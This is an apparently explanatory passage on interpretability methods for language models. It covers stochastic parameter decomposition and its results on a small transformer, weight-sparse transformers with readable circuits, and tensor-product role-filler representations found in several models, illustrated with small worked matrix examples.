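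Researchers can also replace the attention layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents the graphs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University made for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs combine transcoders with units called low-rank sparse attention. Researchers can inspect each unit's attention pattern. The units are simpler than the original heads, but they are still a form of attention rather than neurons.

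### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the stored weights instead of the activations. Consider again the two neurons that computed $h_1 = A + B$ and $h_2 = A - B$ from a dog signal $A$ and a bicycle signal $B$. Their weight matrix splits into two pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

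One piece of the matrix handles dogs and the other handles bicycles, and each affects both neurons. Deleting the bicycle piece changes nothing for a picture with only a dog. If the matrix were split by neuron instead, every dog would require both pieces. The method favors the split that needs fewer pieces for each input, even if those pieces span multiple neurons.

The first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, gave every component as many numbers as the whole model. With 10,000 components, a model of 67 million parameters would need 670 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) adds that researchers had to choose in advance how many components each input would use, and that the method's gradient-based estimates of a component's importance can be far off.

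Their replacement splits each matrix into pieces that are the product of a column and a row, as in the example:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a weight matrix. It takes the weighted sum $V_c \cdot x$ and writes the result along $U_c$, so it acts like one linear neuron. Describing one subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.36 million for the whole matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

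A small auxiliary network predicts each subcomponent's importance $g_c$ for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the subcomponent stays intact, and if $g_c$ is 0, it may shrink by any amount. The loss has three main parts:

$$L = \underbrace{\Big\|W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top\Big\|^2}_{\text{match the weights}} + \beta_1 \underbrace{D\big(\text{masked output},\ \text{original output}\big)}_{\text{match the behavior}} + \beta_2 \underbrace{\sum_c |g_c|^p}_{\text{use few pieces}}$$

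Here $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and the sums run over all the matrices. (The first term also averages over the parameters, and the full loss repeats the second term with masks in one layer at a time.)

The random multipliers matter because deleting all the unimportant pieces together is too easy a test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting only one changes it by 5, so neither is unimportant. The multipliers also discourage splitting one piece into several. Suppose a decomposition had separate pieces for large and small dogs, each of which wrote the full (1, 1). For a large dog, the piece for small dogs would count as unimportant, but leaving it switched on would double the output.

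### From toy models to a small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on toy models with known mechanisms. It recovered those mechanisms, including in two models where the older method struggled. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used both random multipliers and adversarial ones, which are optimized to do as much damage as possible. They also penalized subcomponents that are important for many inputs, because a single subcomponent could otherwise combine unrelated functions.

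The method split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 were important at any one token position. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. So removing all the subcomponents rated unimportant at once still makes predictions somewhat worse.

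The number of units in use depended less on the number available in the decomposition than in transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their features whether the dictionary was small or large. The decomposition also needed fewer active units than transcoders for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

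Attention layers decompose in the same way as feed-forward layers. In the second attention layer, only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents remained in use. Writing $V$ for the input directions and $U^h$ for the part of an output direction that belongs to head $h$, the score before scaling is

$$s_{t,u}^h = \sum_{c,c'} (V_{Q,c} \cdot \hat{x}_t)\, \big(U_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}^h\big)\, (V_{K,c'} \cdot \hat{x}_u),$$

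where $R_\tau$ is the rotary rotation for tokens $\tau$ positions apart. With 15 × 48 = 720 pairs, the list is far shorter than one of feature pairs, and it is the same for every text. The middle factor also shows the effect of position. If a query and a key subcomponent have activations of 2 and 1.5 and the middle factor is 0.8 for neighboring tokens, the pair adds 2.4 to the score. If the factor is −0.1 for tokens farther apart, the pair subtracts 0.3.

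One pair of subcomponents in this layer behaves much like that. Both are important at more than 96% of positions, and together they favor recent tokens in several heads at once. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating other query subcomponents had no visible effect. A researcher who studied the heads one by one would have found a previous-token head but missed the mechanism it shares with other heads in the layer.

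Another pair acts mainly in one head. Its query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and its key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they direct attention from the verb to the pronoun in phrases such as "it is", but sometimes also to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The pairs account for such errors as well as the intended behavior because they come from the model's own weights.

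The softmax remains outside the decomposition, as it does with feature pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent affects another but cannot be used to compute the output without the original model. They estimate these effects from gradients, which can understate a subcomponent's influence on attention weights.

How much a graph can leave out depends on how it is tested. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. A graph of only 14 subcomponents predicts the bracket correctly when the other subcomponents are scaled down to their predicted importance, but it fails completely when the multipliers are chosen adversarially. The graph that passes the adversarial test is far more intricate. The small graph still identifies parts that matter, because removing two of its subcomponents from the original model lowered the probability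 of ">" to 0.046.

The decomposition as a whole is only moderately robust. The KL divergence between the model's output and the original was 0.83 with 20 steps of adversarial optimization, but 40 with 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues say complete robustness may be the wrong goal, since an adversary can combine the slight interference from many unused pieces into a large effect. They don't know how much robustness is enough, so it is unclear whether explanations of single texts will combine into an explanation of the model.

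As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one subcomponent that responds to the start of an emoticon, so that the model would finish emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but adjusting the model by a conventional method, with 947 training examples, raised the probability of "o" with fewer side effects. They had also picked a task for which the model had specialized subcomponents, so the result shows that a subcomponent can have the effect its interpretation predicts, but not that most do.

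### Training with few connections

Researchers can also train a model so that its own neurons and connections are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each task, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not need.

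Sparse weights also restrict rotations of the residual stream. A rotation that turns the incoming weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71) replaces one connection with two. A limit on the number of connections therefore favors some axes over others, which makes single coordinates better candidates for interpretation.

One of the resulting circuits closes a quotation in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The attention score is still the product of a query and a key, so the circuit contains an input-dependent weight, but that weight depends on so few signals that a person can follow it.

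At a given size, models with fewer connections are easier to interpret but predict text less well. Making the models larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits also come from specially trained models, and Gao and colleagues have only preliminary results on using them to explain an ordinary transformer. Transcoders and parameter decomposition, by contrast, start from an existing model.

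### Products of roles and fillers

The methods based on features describe a vector as a sum of directions, and a plain sum has no place for word order. If "cats chase dogs" is the sum of one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" has the same sum. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that neural networks solve this problem with products. Each word, or filler, has a vector $f_i$, and each position in the structure, or role, has a vector $r_i$. The representation of the whole is

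$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and $W$ and $b$ turn the resulting table of numbers into a vector.

Let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

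Multiplying the second matrix by the subject vector gives (0, 1), or "dogs", so the subject can be recovered.

A sum of ordinary features could also represent order if it had a separate feature for "cats as subject", "cats as object" and so on. With 10,000 words and 10 roles, that would take 100,000 features, compared with 10,010 vectors for words and roles. McCoy and colleagues think such separate features are unlikely, partly because their fitted equations also work for new combinations of words and roles. An equation fitted without any sentence that had "scientist" as its subject still represented such sentences correctly.

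To test the proposal, they fitted the equation to a network's vectors, replaced the real vectors with the fitted ones, and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the same output. The equation closely approximated the vectors in seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b in most detail, on arithmetic, logic, code and language, and its behavior changed little with the fitted vectors.

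McCoy and colleagues also changed the roles directly. In the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the role of subject's adjective to the role of object's adjective. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is good evidence that later parts of the model use the structure, because a pattern that merely correlated with word order would not have produced this change.

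The evidence is less informative about how the model builds these vectors. The equation replaces every computation before them, including all the attention weights, and the researchers choose the roles before fitting it. It can represent "doctor" as the subject, but it doesn't show which heads computed that the doctor was the one who helped.
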